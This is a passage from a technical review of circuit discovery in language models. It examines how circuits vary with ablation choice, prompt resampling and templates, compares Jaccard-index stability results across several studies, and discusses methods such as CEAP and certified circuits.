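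Mahale has registered a plan for a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it, according to the August preprint. Mahale also maintains and offers commercial licenses for Glassbox, a toolkit that drafts Annex IV documents from circuit results, and has a patent pending on part of it. The preprint's conclusion makes a single automated draft look less reliable, but it could also increase demand for software that checks such drafts. Registering the plan in advance gives some protection against bias from this commercial interest, but an independent rerun would give more.

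### A rule for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a test for whether a claim is stable enough to give to a regulator. The provider first lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. That code can't be a language model. The provider then runs all the combinations and computes

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

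where $n_c$ is the number of runs that gave claim $c$ and $N$ is the number that gave any claim. The provider may file the most common claim if $\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. The filing must also include the rate of disagreement and the share of discarded runs for each option.

If the regulator tolerates disagreement in 5% of runs, at least 7,183 of Mahale's 7,561 usable runs would have to agree. About 3,110 did, so the IOI claim fails. It would pass only with a tolerance of almost 59%.

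The rule's main advantage is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which ablation or metric is right. But the provider still chooses which settings to list, and a shorter list usually makes agreement easier. The rule also leaves discarded runs out of $N$. If they counted as disagreement, $\pi^*$ would be about 20% instead of 41%. A vague claim such as "the circuit includes at least one attention head" can also pass, because it would be true in nearly every run, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it. The rule can reject unstable claims, but it can't show that a stable one is correct or useful.

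### Do different ablations answer different questions?

Some researchers would reply that zero, mean and corrupt-value ablation measure different things, so they may find different circuits. Miller and colleagues support this view with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". This requires the position, and one edge carries only that information from the input to an attention head.

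The position information is the same for every prompt, so replacing the edge with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so it puts the edge in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had judged three algorithms that search with corrupt values against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

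They draw the same distinction for IOI. Zero ablation suits a team that wants to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that the next word is a name, while mean ablation suits a team that wants to study only how the model predicts the right name.

For plain EAP, it's possible to calculate exactly where the two tests disagree. Let $z_u$ be the sender's output, $\mu_u$ its mean and $g$ the gradient at the receiver. The edge's score is $-z_u^\top g$ with zero ablation and $(\mu_u - z_u)^\top g$ with mean ablation, so the difference is

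$$-\mu_u^\top g$$

The two rankings can differ only because of the constant part of each component's output, as predicted in the reply. But some of that constant part depends only on which component the biases are assigned to. For example, folding the value biases into the attention layer's bias changes the zero-ablation score but not the model's predictions, so that change in score can't reflect how the model does the task.

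Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They made many variants of four published circuits by swapping some of each circuit's parts for others, keeping the size constant. They scored each variant's faithfulness under each ablation, using a metric based on KL divergence. They then measured how well each variant reproduced the model's answers on separate prompts, always ablating with values from other prompts. For Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a range of years, they instead checked whether the second year was later than the first. The table shows how often the variant with the better faithfulness score did worse on the separate prompts.

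| Task | Values from other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The errors are least common when both measurements use the same ablation, as we would expect if the reply is right. But the comparison isn't neutral, because Geng and colleagues define the better circuit by a test that replaces activations with values from other prompts. Someone who prefers zero ablation could reject that standard.

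The first column is harder to explain away, because both its measurements use the same ablation. They still differ in the prompts and the metric, and a circuit can change the output probabilities without changing the answer. Among circuits from four real discovery methods, including EAP and ACDC, such errors occurred in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. When they restored some of the original signals, the wrong preference reversed in 96 of 100 cases. They selected both the cases and the signals, so this shows that the replaced signals can cause such errors, but not how often they do.

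The reply also weakens the claim that a published circuit can support. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, finds its circuits using values from corrupt prompts. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. If the first two explain the behaviour only when ablated with corrupt-prompt values, their descriptions have to name that ablation. A reader who sees only "the docstring circuit" will expect it to score well under other ablations, as the Llama-3.2-1B circuit did under mean ablation.

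Some results hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. It reports that removing certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. This consistency is better evidence that the heads matter than a high score under one ablation.

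A team should therefore state its question along with its ablation. If it wants to know how the model chooses between two names, means or corrupt values are appropriate replacements, and a low score under zero ablation isn't a failure. If it claims that a component matters in general, it should repeat the test with at least one other replacement value. It should also publish circuits at several fixed sizes, so that other teams can compare circuits of the same size.

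Disagreements about the metric and the averaging take less compute to resolve. For 1,000 prompts, GPT-2's final logits take up about 200 megabytes in 32-bit precision. If a team saves these logits for both the full model and the circuit, anyone can compute the logit difference, the accuracy or the KL divergence, and average them either way, without running the model again.

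## Measuring how much the circuit depends on the sample

To measure how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it, a team has to rerun the discovery with different prompts, keep everything else fixed, and count the edges that change. Rerunning it on the same prompts can't show this dependence.

### Redrawing the prompts

The most direct test uses new prompts. A team that found its IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of sentences can generate ten more sets of 1,000 pairs with no sentence in common, run the whole discovery on each set, and compute the Jaccard index for all 45 pairs of circuits. Each set should be as large as the original, because smaller sets give noisier scores. The circuits should also have the same number of edges. The 45 values aren't independent, because each circuit appears in nine of them, so their average is less precise than an average of 45 independent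 values.

Some tasks don't have enough prompts for this. MIB's multiple-choice task, for example, has only 110 training prompts. The usual substitute is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new set of the same size from the existing prompts with replacement. If a team draws 1,000 pairs from 1,000, some pairs appear several times and about 368 don't appear at all.

For EAP and EAP-IG, the bootstrap needs no further runs of the model if the team has saved the score of every edge on every pair. In GPT-2 small, these scores take up about 130 megabytes for 1,000 pairs. For each draw, the team averages the saved scores of the drawn pairs and selects edges as usual. ACDC needs a full search for each draw.

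A Jaccard index from bootstrap draws isn't comparable with one from fresh samples, because bootstrap draws share the sampling errors of the prompts they come from. Suppose that no edge in GPT-2 small has any true effect, so that the scores are independent, normally distributed noise. Two fresh samples then give unrelated rankings, and the circuits made of their top 1% of edges have an expected index of about 0.005. The scores from two bootstrap draws of the same sample have a correlation of about 0.5, which raises the expected index to about 0.05. The problem is smaller for edges with strong effects, but a team that has a prompt generator should still use fresh samples.

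### Why close scores change places

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their mean. So an edge does matter more on some prompts than on others, and EAP adds estimation error to this variation.

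If an edge's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. That error could still change which edges are in the circuit, because the circuit depends on the ranking of the edges, and many near the cutoff may have scores that differ by only a few percent.

Suppose the true mean scores of two edges are $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0.95$, so they differ by 5%, and each edge's standard deviation $\sigma$ equals its mean. If the errors are independent, the chance that the weaker edge ranks higher after $n$ prompts is about

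$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 prompts, the fraction is 0.05 × 10/1.38 = 0.36, which gives a chance of about 36%. The table also shows the result when the standard deviation is only half the mean, as for many exact effects.

| Prompts | Standard deviation equal to the mean | Standard deviation half the mean |
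|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 |

The last column shows the limit of what a better estimator could achieve. Even if EAP had no estimation error, a sample of 100 prompts would put these two edges in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

Real errors aren't independent, because the same prompts determine both scores. If a prompt that raises one score tends to raise the other, some of the error cancels when the scores are compared. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a swap falls to 30% at 100 prompts and 5% at 1,000.

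When two edges swap ranks, the circuit changes only if the cutoff lies between them, but a model with 32,491 edges can have dozens of edges close to the cutoff. Pruning can enlarge the change by removing other edges that the swap disconnects.

### Méloux and colleagues' resampling results

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement (SVA), using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and ran the full circuit discovery on each sample. They also ran it on new datasets from the generators and, except for SVA, on paraphrased prompts. They considered the SVA prompts too simple to paraphrase. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

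| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
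| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The published averages cover different sets of tasks. On the five rows that have all three values, the bootstrap averages 0.43 and the other two tests average 0.75 and 0.80, an even wider gap than in the published averages.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This doesn't explain why new datasets give more similar circuits than bootstrap draws. A new dataset of the same size also has sampling error, so its circuits should be about as similar as bootstrap circuits, or less. The circuits also differ greatly in quality. On IOI in Llama, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two kinds of dataset probably differ in something else, such as their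 size or the kind of sentences. The bootstrap score of 0.561 is evidence that the circuits are unstable, but the comparison with 0.790 is hard to interpret because Méloux and colleagues don't state how many prompts either kind of dataset contains.

The perfect score for SVA in GPT-2 small comes from a single-edge circuit, so it shows only that one edge ranks far above the rest. This is a much weaker result than a stable circuit of 200 edges.

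Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the discovery settings. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell gives the circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit, the most central of the seven, followed by the circuit's number of edges in brackets. "Sum" and "median" are ways of combining scores across prompts. "Clean-corrupted" averages the gradients at the clean and corrupt prompts, without any steps in between.

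| Method, aggregation and replacement value | Greater-Than | IOI | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupt | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupt | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupt | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) |
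| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupt | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupt | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) |

These circuits are so small that the index changes in large steps. The lowest IOI value, 0.071, is for circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. The Greater-Than value of 0.086 is for circuits of 10 and 28 edges, so the index couldn't have been higher than 0.36.

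Most of the circuits also reproduce the model's behavior poorly. All seven differ from the full model on at least 69% of prompts on IOI and at least 73% on SVA. A team that finds its circuit changing this much should first check whether the circuit has enough edges to do the task. In GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuits have about 20 edges and differ from the model on only 11% of prompts, the bootstrap index is 0.67. That is still far from full agreement, so poor circuits can't fully explain the variation.

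**The 0.8 threshold.** Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap draws. Two circuits of 200 edges each have an index of 0.8 when they share about 178 edges. Of the eight bootstrap results in the first table, only the one for the SVA circuit with one edge meets the threshold.

### Checking for a stable core

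An average Jaccard index can't show whether the changes affect all of a circuit's edges or only some of them. For that, the team can count the share of draws $f_e$ in which each edge $e$ appears. If all circuits have the same size, the average index is roughly

$$\bar J \approx \frac{\sum_e f_e^2}{2\sum_e f_e - \sum_e f_e^2}$$

because two draws share $\sum_e f_e^2$ edges on average. Suppose every circuit has 200 edges. In one model, 100 edges appear in every draw and the other 100 places go to a changing selection from 400 weaker edges, each of which appears a quarter of the time. The sum of squares is 100 + 400/16 = 125, and the index is 125/275, or 0.45. In another model, 320 edges each appear in 62.5% of draws. The sum of squares is again 125, so the index is also 0.45. The circuit in the first model has 100 edges that a paper could safely describe, but the circuit in the second has none.

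Méloux and colleagues published such counts for 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, varying the samples and several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Only four edges in their list of the most frequent ones appeared in more than 80%, although a figure caption gives seven.

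### Chance overlap and CircuitKIT's stability claim

By contrast, Seth and colleagues write that EAP, EAP-IG and the related method EAP-GP give highly stable circuits across resamples in CircuitKIT. But CircuitKIT scores whole components or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges.

The index can differ greatly depending on whether it compares components or edges. Suppose one circuit runs from the input to head A, from A to head B, and from B to the output, while in another, A and B each read from the input and write to the output. Both circuits contain the same heads, so their component index is 1, but they share only two of five distinct edges, so their edge index is 0.4. A component's score also sums the effects of many connections, so some of the errors in those effects can cancel.

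Circuit size matters too, because large circuits overlap by chance. If two circuits each contain $k$ randomly chosen edges out of $E$, they share about $k^2/E$, which gives an expected index of about

$$J_0 = \frac{k^2/E}{2k-k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}$$

The same formula works for components.

| Share of the model in each circuit | Edges in GPT-2 small | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 325 | 0.005 |
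| 10% | 3,249 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 29,242 | 0.82 |

Two random circuits that each contain 90% of the edges would therefore pass the 0.8 threshold. Chance overlap is negligible for small circuits like those of Méloux and colleagues. Two random circuits of 200 edges, for example, have an expected index of 0.003. Component circuits usually contain a larger share of the model, so chance overlap is higher. The expected index is 0.10 for two random sets of 26 heads out of 144, the number in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

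A team can correct for this with $(J-J_0)/(1-J_0)$, which is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical circuits. An index of 0.8 between circuits that each contain half the model becomes 0.70. Readers therefore need the circuit size and the type of unit alongside any stability figure. If the circuits are made of edges, the team can also list the components those edges connect and publish an index for the edges and another for the components, which would show how much of the instability is in the connections alone.

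The sampling seed had a small effect in Mahale's grid for a similar reason. Mahale compared coarse claims about layers and circuit size, which can stay the same when the list of edges changes. If a new sample replaces 60 edges in a circuit of 200 with 60 others from the same layers, the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 140/260, or 0.54, but the claims may not change at all.

### More stable ways to score and select edges

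**CEAP.** Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to reduce the instability by improving the scores. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some of the steps. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(z_u^{k+1}-z_u^k\big)^\top \nabla_v M(x^k)$$

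Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of the $K$ steps from corrupt to clean, $z_u^k$ is the sender's output for that input, and $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The edge contributes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2, which is the score CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 1, which is five times the correct value.

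Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on IOI, SVA and Greater-Than in four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit with each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They tested each template separately because they found that templates activate different circuits. CEAP's Jaccard index was generally higher than or about equal to EAP-IG's across the circuit sizes they tried. CEAP mainly improved stability, since its circuits weren't consistently more faithful.

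They used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG. Using 200 steps takes 40 times as many gradient computations, and CEAP's advantage might be different with only five. CEAP also can't remove the variation in the exact effects, so edges with similar effects would still swap ranks in small samples.

**Bootstrapped edge selection.** Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but filtered the edges in their MIB shared task entry, *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores on IOI in GPT-2, and 6.5% did on the multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. They suspected these scores were mostly noise, so they removed edges whose sign was uncertain.

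The filter runs EAP-IG on $\tau = 10$ bootstrap draws and keeps an edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a fixed threshold. In this formula, $\mu_e$ is the edge's average score across the draws and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation.

This interval understates the sampling error because it divides $\sigma_e$ by $\sqrt{\tau}$. Each draw already gives an average over the whole dataset, so $\sigma_e$ alone estimates the standard error. More draws would narrow the interval further without adding new prompts. With ten draws, the interval extends only 0.62 standard errors to either side of the mean and would contain the true average less than half the time. If the threshold is zero, an edge one standard error above zero passes. Using $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$ would be a stricter test.

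Even this lenient filter raised the circuit performance ratio (CPR) on the validation prompts in all six pairs of task and model, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 on IOI in GPT-2. But it worsened the circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, in four of the six. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The team therefore used the filter only in its method for CPR, along with a different way of building the circuit. On the public test prompts, the two changes together beat the standard method in four of six cases.

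Nikankin and colleagues didn't measure the Jaccard index, so it's unclear whether the filtered circuits are more stable. An edge can also keep its sign but drop in the ranking. With 1,000 prompts, the two edges in the earlier example would almost never turn negative, but they would swap ranks 13% of the time.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) select edges by how often they appear across repeated runs of circuit discovery. They delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, run the discovery on the remaining prompts, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit only if they can be confident that it appears in more than a chosen share of runs, such as 90%. If an edge is neither reliably in nor reliably out, the procedure makes no decision about it and leaves it out of the circuit. Because the procedure tests all 32,491 edges at once, an edge must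 appear in about 950 of the 1,000 runs to pass a 90% threshold.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about small changes to the dataset. On IOI, each run deletes each prompt with a probability of 95%. Replacing nine prompts can change a run only if at least one of them survives the deletion, which has a probability of $1-0.95^9$, or 37%. An edge with more than 90% of the votes would therefore keep at least 53%. With ten replacements, its share could fall just below half, so the guarantee covers nine. Anani and colleagues say the guarantee is that the edge stays in the certified circuit, but their proof shows only that it keeps a majority, which may not be enough to pass the 90% threshold again.

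They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with 100 training prompts per task. For each task, the next table shows the share of the model's edges that are in the circuit that was most accurate on new prompts of the same kind. All of these circuits were 100% accurate on those prompts. IOI-Hard is a version of IOI with longer prompts.

| Task | EAP-IG | Certified circuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 58% |
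| IOI-Hard | 20% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% | 75% |

The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the code reuses the model's computations for each prompt.

For IOI-Hard and Greater-Than, the deletion probability was 99%. With 100 prompts, each run would keep one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none. If these empty runs gave no circuit, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, so none would pass. The procedure must therefore handle empty runs differently. Anyone who reuses it should record how, because the guarantee assumes independent deletions.

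A guarantee for nine changed prompts also doesn't cover another laboratory's sample, in which all 100 prompts may be new. In image models, Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits from different datasets generally overlapped more than ordinary ones. To test this in GPT-2, a team could run the procedure on two disjoint sets of IOI prompts and check whether the two sets of certified edges overlap more than two ordinary EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

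## When different prompts give different circuits

The IOI prompts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to" both have the answer "Mary". Running the same discovery method on prompts from each template may still produce two circuits with few edges in common. The model might use a different mechanism for each template. It might instead contain several circuits that do the same computation, and the method returns only one of them. Or the method might have picked up quirks of the dataset, such as edges that respond to one particular noun.

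| Explanation | Circuit from a new sample of the same template | Each circuit tested on the other template |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanisms | Nearly the same | Fails |
| Several circuits for one computation | May differ | Works |
| Accidents of the data | Differs | Works about as well as on its own template |

These two tests can't distinguish interchangeable circuits from accidents of the data. To tell them apart, the team can delete the edges that appear in only one of the circuits and score that circuit on new prompts. The score should fall if those edges form a working alternative route and hardly change if they are accidental. More than one explanation can also be true of the same pair of circuits.

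### Template groups in subject–verb agreement

Wu and colleagues tested whether prompt templates affect circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For each task, they used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then compared the circuits. For subject–verb agreement (SVA) in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

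Chance features of the data can't easily explain this. They should affect a circuit most when it is found on a single prompt, yet the single-prompt circuits still agreed within each group. The evidence is weaker for IOI in GPT-2 small, where Wu and colleagues wanted circuits whose faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of the full model's, but even 6,000 edges weren't enough.

The templates also differ in where the corruption falls. Wu and colleagues list 15 SVA sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of them, the clean and corrupt prompts differ in the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". In the other nine, they differ earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and" and its singular version, so the model has to move information about the subject to the end of the sentence before it can choose a verb. Some of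 the difference between circuits may therefore depend on the position of the corruption.

Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits for those two example prompts. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.126. The scores below are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Edges left intact | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
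|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the senators circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction on the teachers prompt. But a circuit with no effect could give a similar score. With an empty circuit, every edge carries its value from "The teachers the parents", which requires the other verb form, so the score should be negative too. The corrupt prompt's score would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it.

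The swap worked fairly well in the other direction. The teachers circuit kept most of the score on the senators prompt, even though the two circuits share only about an eighth of their combined edges. Circuits with few edges in common can therefore be partly interchangeable.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every template. But in their SVA experiment, 30 template versions produced only two groups of circuits, so a model may need far fewer circuits than there are ways to phrase the task.

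They also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights use the same circuit for every template. The task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance, so sparsity didn't make the circuits more alike.

Franco and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a method that traces information through the model without patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that their single-prompt IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B formed families that followed the prompt templates. The same head could also carry different signals in different templates, so two circuits with the same edges may still compute different things.

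### Changing only the words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an experiment that keeps the prompt structure fixed and changes how common the words are. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, and should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four bands of frequency in Pythia's training data, except in a control condition that mixes the bands. The researchers ran ACDC on three independent samples for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

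The table shows how similar the circuits were and how often they produced the right word.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
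| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits look very different even when they come from the same word-frequency band. Word frequency explains only a small part of the difference, and a circuit found in one band loses little accuracy when tested on another. We would expect these results if ACDC returns one of several workable circuits or adds accidental edges, but not if the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

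To separate those two possibilities, the researchers sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. Edges found in only one condition rarely recurred, and about 1% of them appeared in all three samples. The edges common to all five conditions were less accurate on their own than the full circuits. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of that gap, except in Pythia-70m, where the estimate was too unstable. Most of the rare edges were therefore unnecessary.

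Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers added each band's "specific" edges to the edges common to all conditions, and found that the additions helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model, though, the added edges closed the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits, a gain of 0.12 to 0.76. Elsewhere, the paper reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. Either those edges can substitute for the more widely shared ones, or the experiment added every edge outside the common set, in which case it's unsurprising that the additions helped on other bands.

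The researchers also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determined which rule applied. One rule required copying a word from the prompt, and the other required using a memorised table. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Swapping circuits between rules cut accuracy from almost 100% to 58%, not far above the accuracy of guessing between the two rules' answers. The tests can therefore detect a clean split between mechanisms, but they might miss a subtler one in a pretrained model.

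The averages in the table also hide how much accuracy depends on the direction of transfer. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92% of the time on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were right only 72% of the time on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits contain more edges. Whether or not size is the cause, a team that swapped in a common-word circuit would lose accuracy on rare words.

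A smaller subject-verb agreement (SVA) experiment gave similar results, with an own-band advantage of at most 1.9 percentage points. These results don't contradict Wu and colleagues, because every prompt had the same basic structure. Unlike new nouns, a new template can change where the model has to find the subject.

### What a single circuit can hide

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked what happens if the model needs two mechanisms for a dataset but the method returns only one circuit. They combined addition problems with entity binding, where a prompt states which object is in each of several boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

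| Prompts used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was at least as faithful as each specialised circuit on its own task. It largely merged the two, with 28% of its edges in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore can't show that the model uses a single mechanism for a dataset. The model has about a million edges, so a circuit made of the top 5% is large enough to contain two mechanisms.

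Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant had 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. To see whether the circuit from variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, they computed

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

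where $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C_i$ on the test prompts $D_j$. Comparing the two circuits on the same prompts matters, because some variants are harder to explain with any circuit of that size. A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise level estimated by resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
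| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total depends heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. One entity-binding circuit, found on questions about the first object in a list, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions.

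The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence for different mechanisms. A one-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism might contain the other, or the two might only partly overlap. Some one-way failures could also come from sampling, since the noise level accounts for the choice of test prompts but not discovery prompts. A second circuit from the same variant might fail too.

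Edge overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction. A team with only the edge lists couldn't have told one-way pairs from two-way pairs.

### Similar circuits for unrelated tasks

Finding the same components on every prompt isn't enough to identify a task's mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures how consistent circuits are within a task and how specific they are to it. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks and selected the top 10% of components for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit.

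The components were nearly as important for other tasks, which weakens what looks like strong evidence of a common mechanism. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. The conclusion also held with mean ablation.

Part of the reason is that a few large components appear in almost every circuit. Only 26 of Gemma-2 2B's 234 components are MLPs, yet MLPs made up more than 90% of its EAP-IG circuits. Two circuits of 23 MLPs each would have to share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks are.

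Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. The task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's neurons, but removing those neurons hurt performance on that task far more than on other tasks. Whether two prompts "use the same circuit" can therefore depend on the unit of analysis.

The choice of scoring method also had a large effect. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different signal, and its component circuit for a task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuit for the same task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Teams studying the effect of templates should therefore use the same scoring method for every template.

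### Testing whether two circuits do the same job

Swapping circuits between datasets is the most direct test. A team that has found circuit A on one template and circuit B on another should score both on new prompts from both templates, with the same number of edges in each circuit. It also needs two comparisons:

- a circuit from a new sample of template A, to show how much of the difference comes from sampling
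- a circuit of the same size from an unrelated task, to show how well any large set of important edges would do

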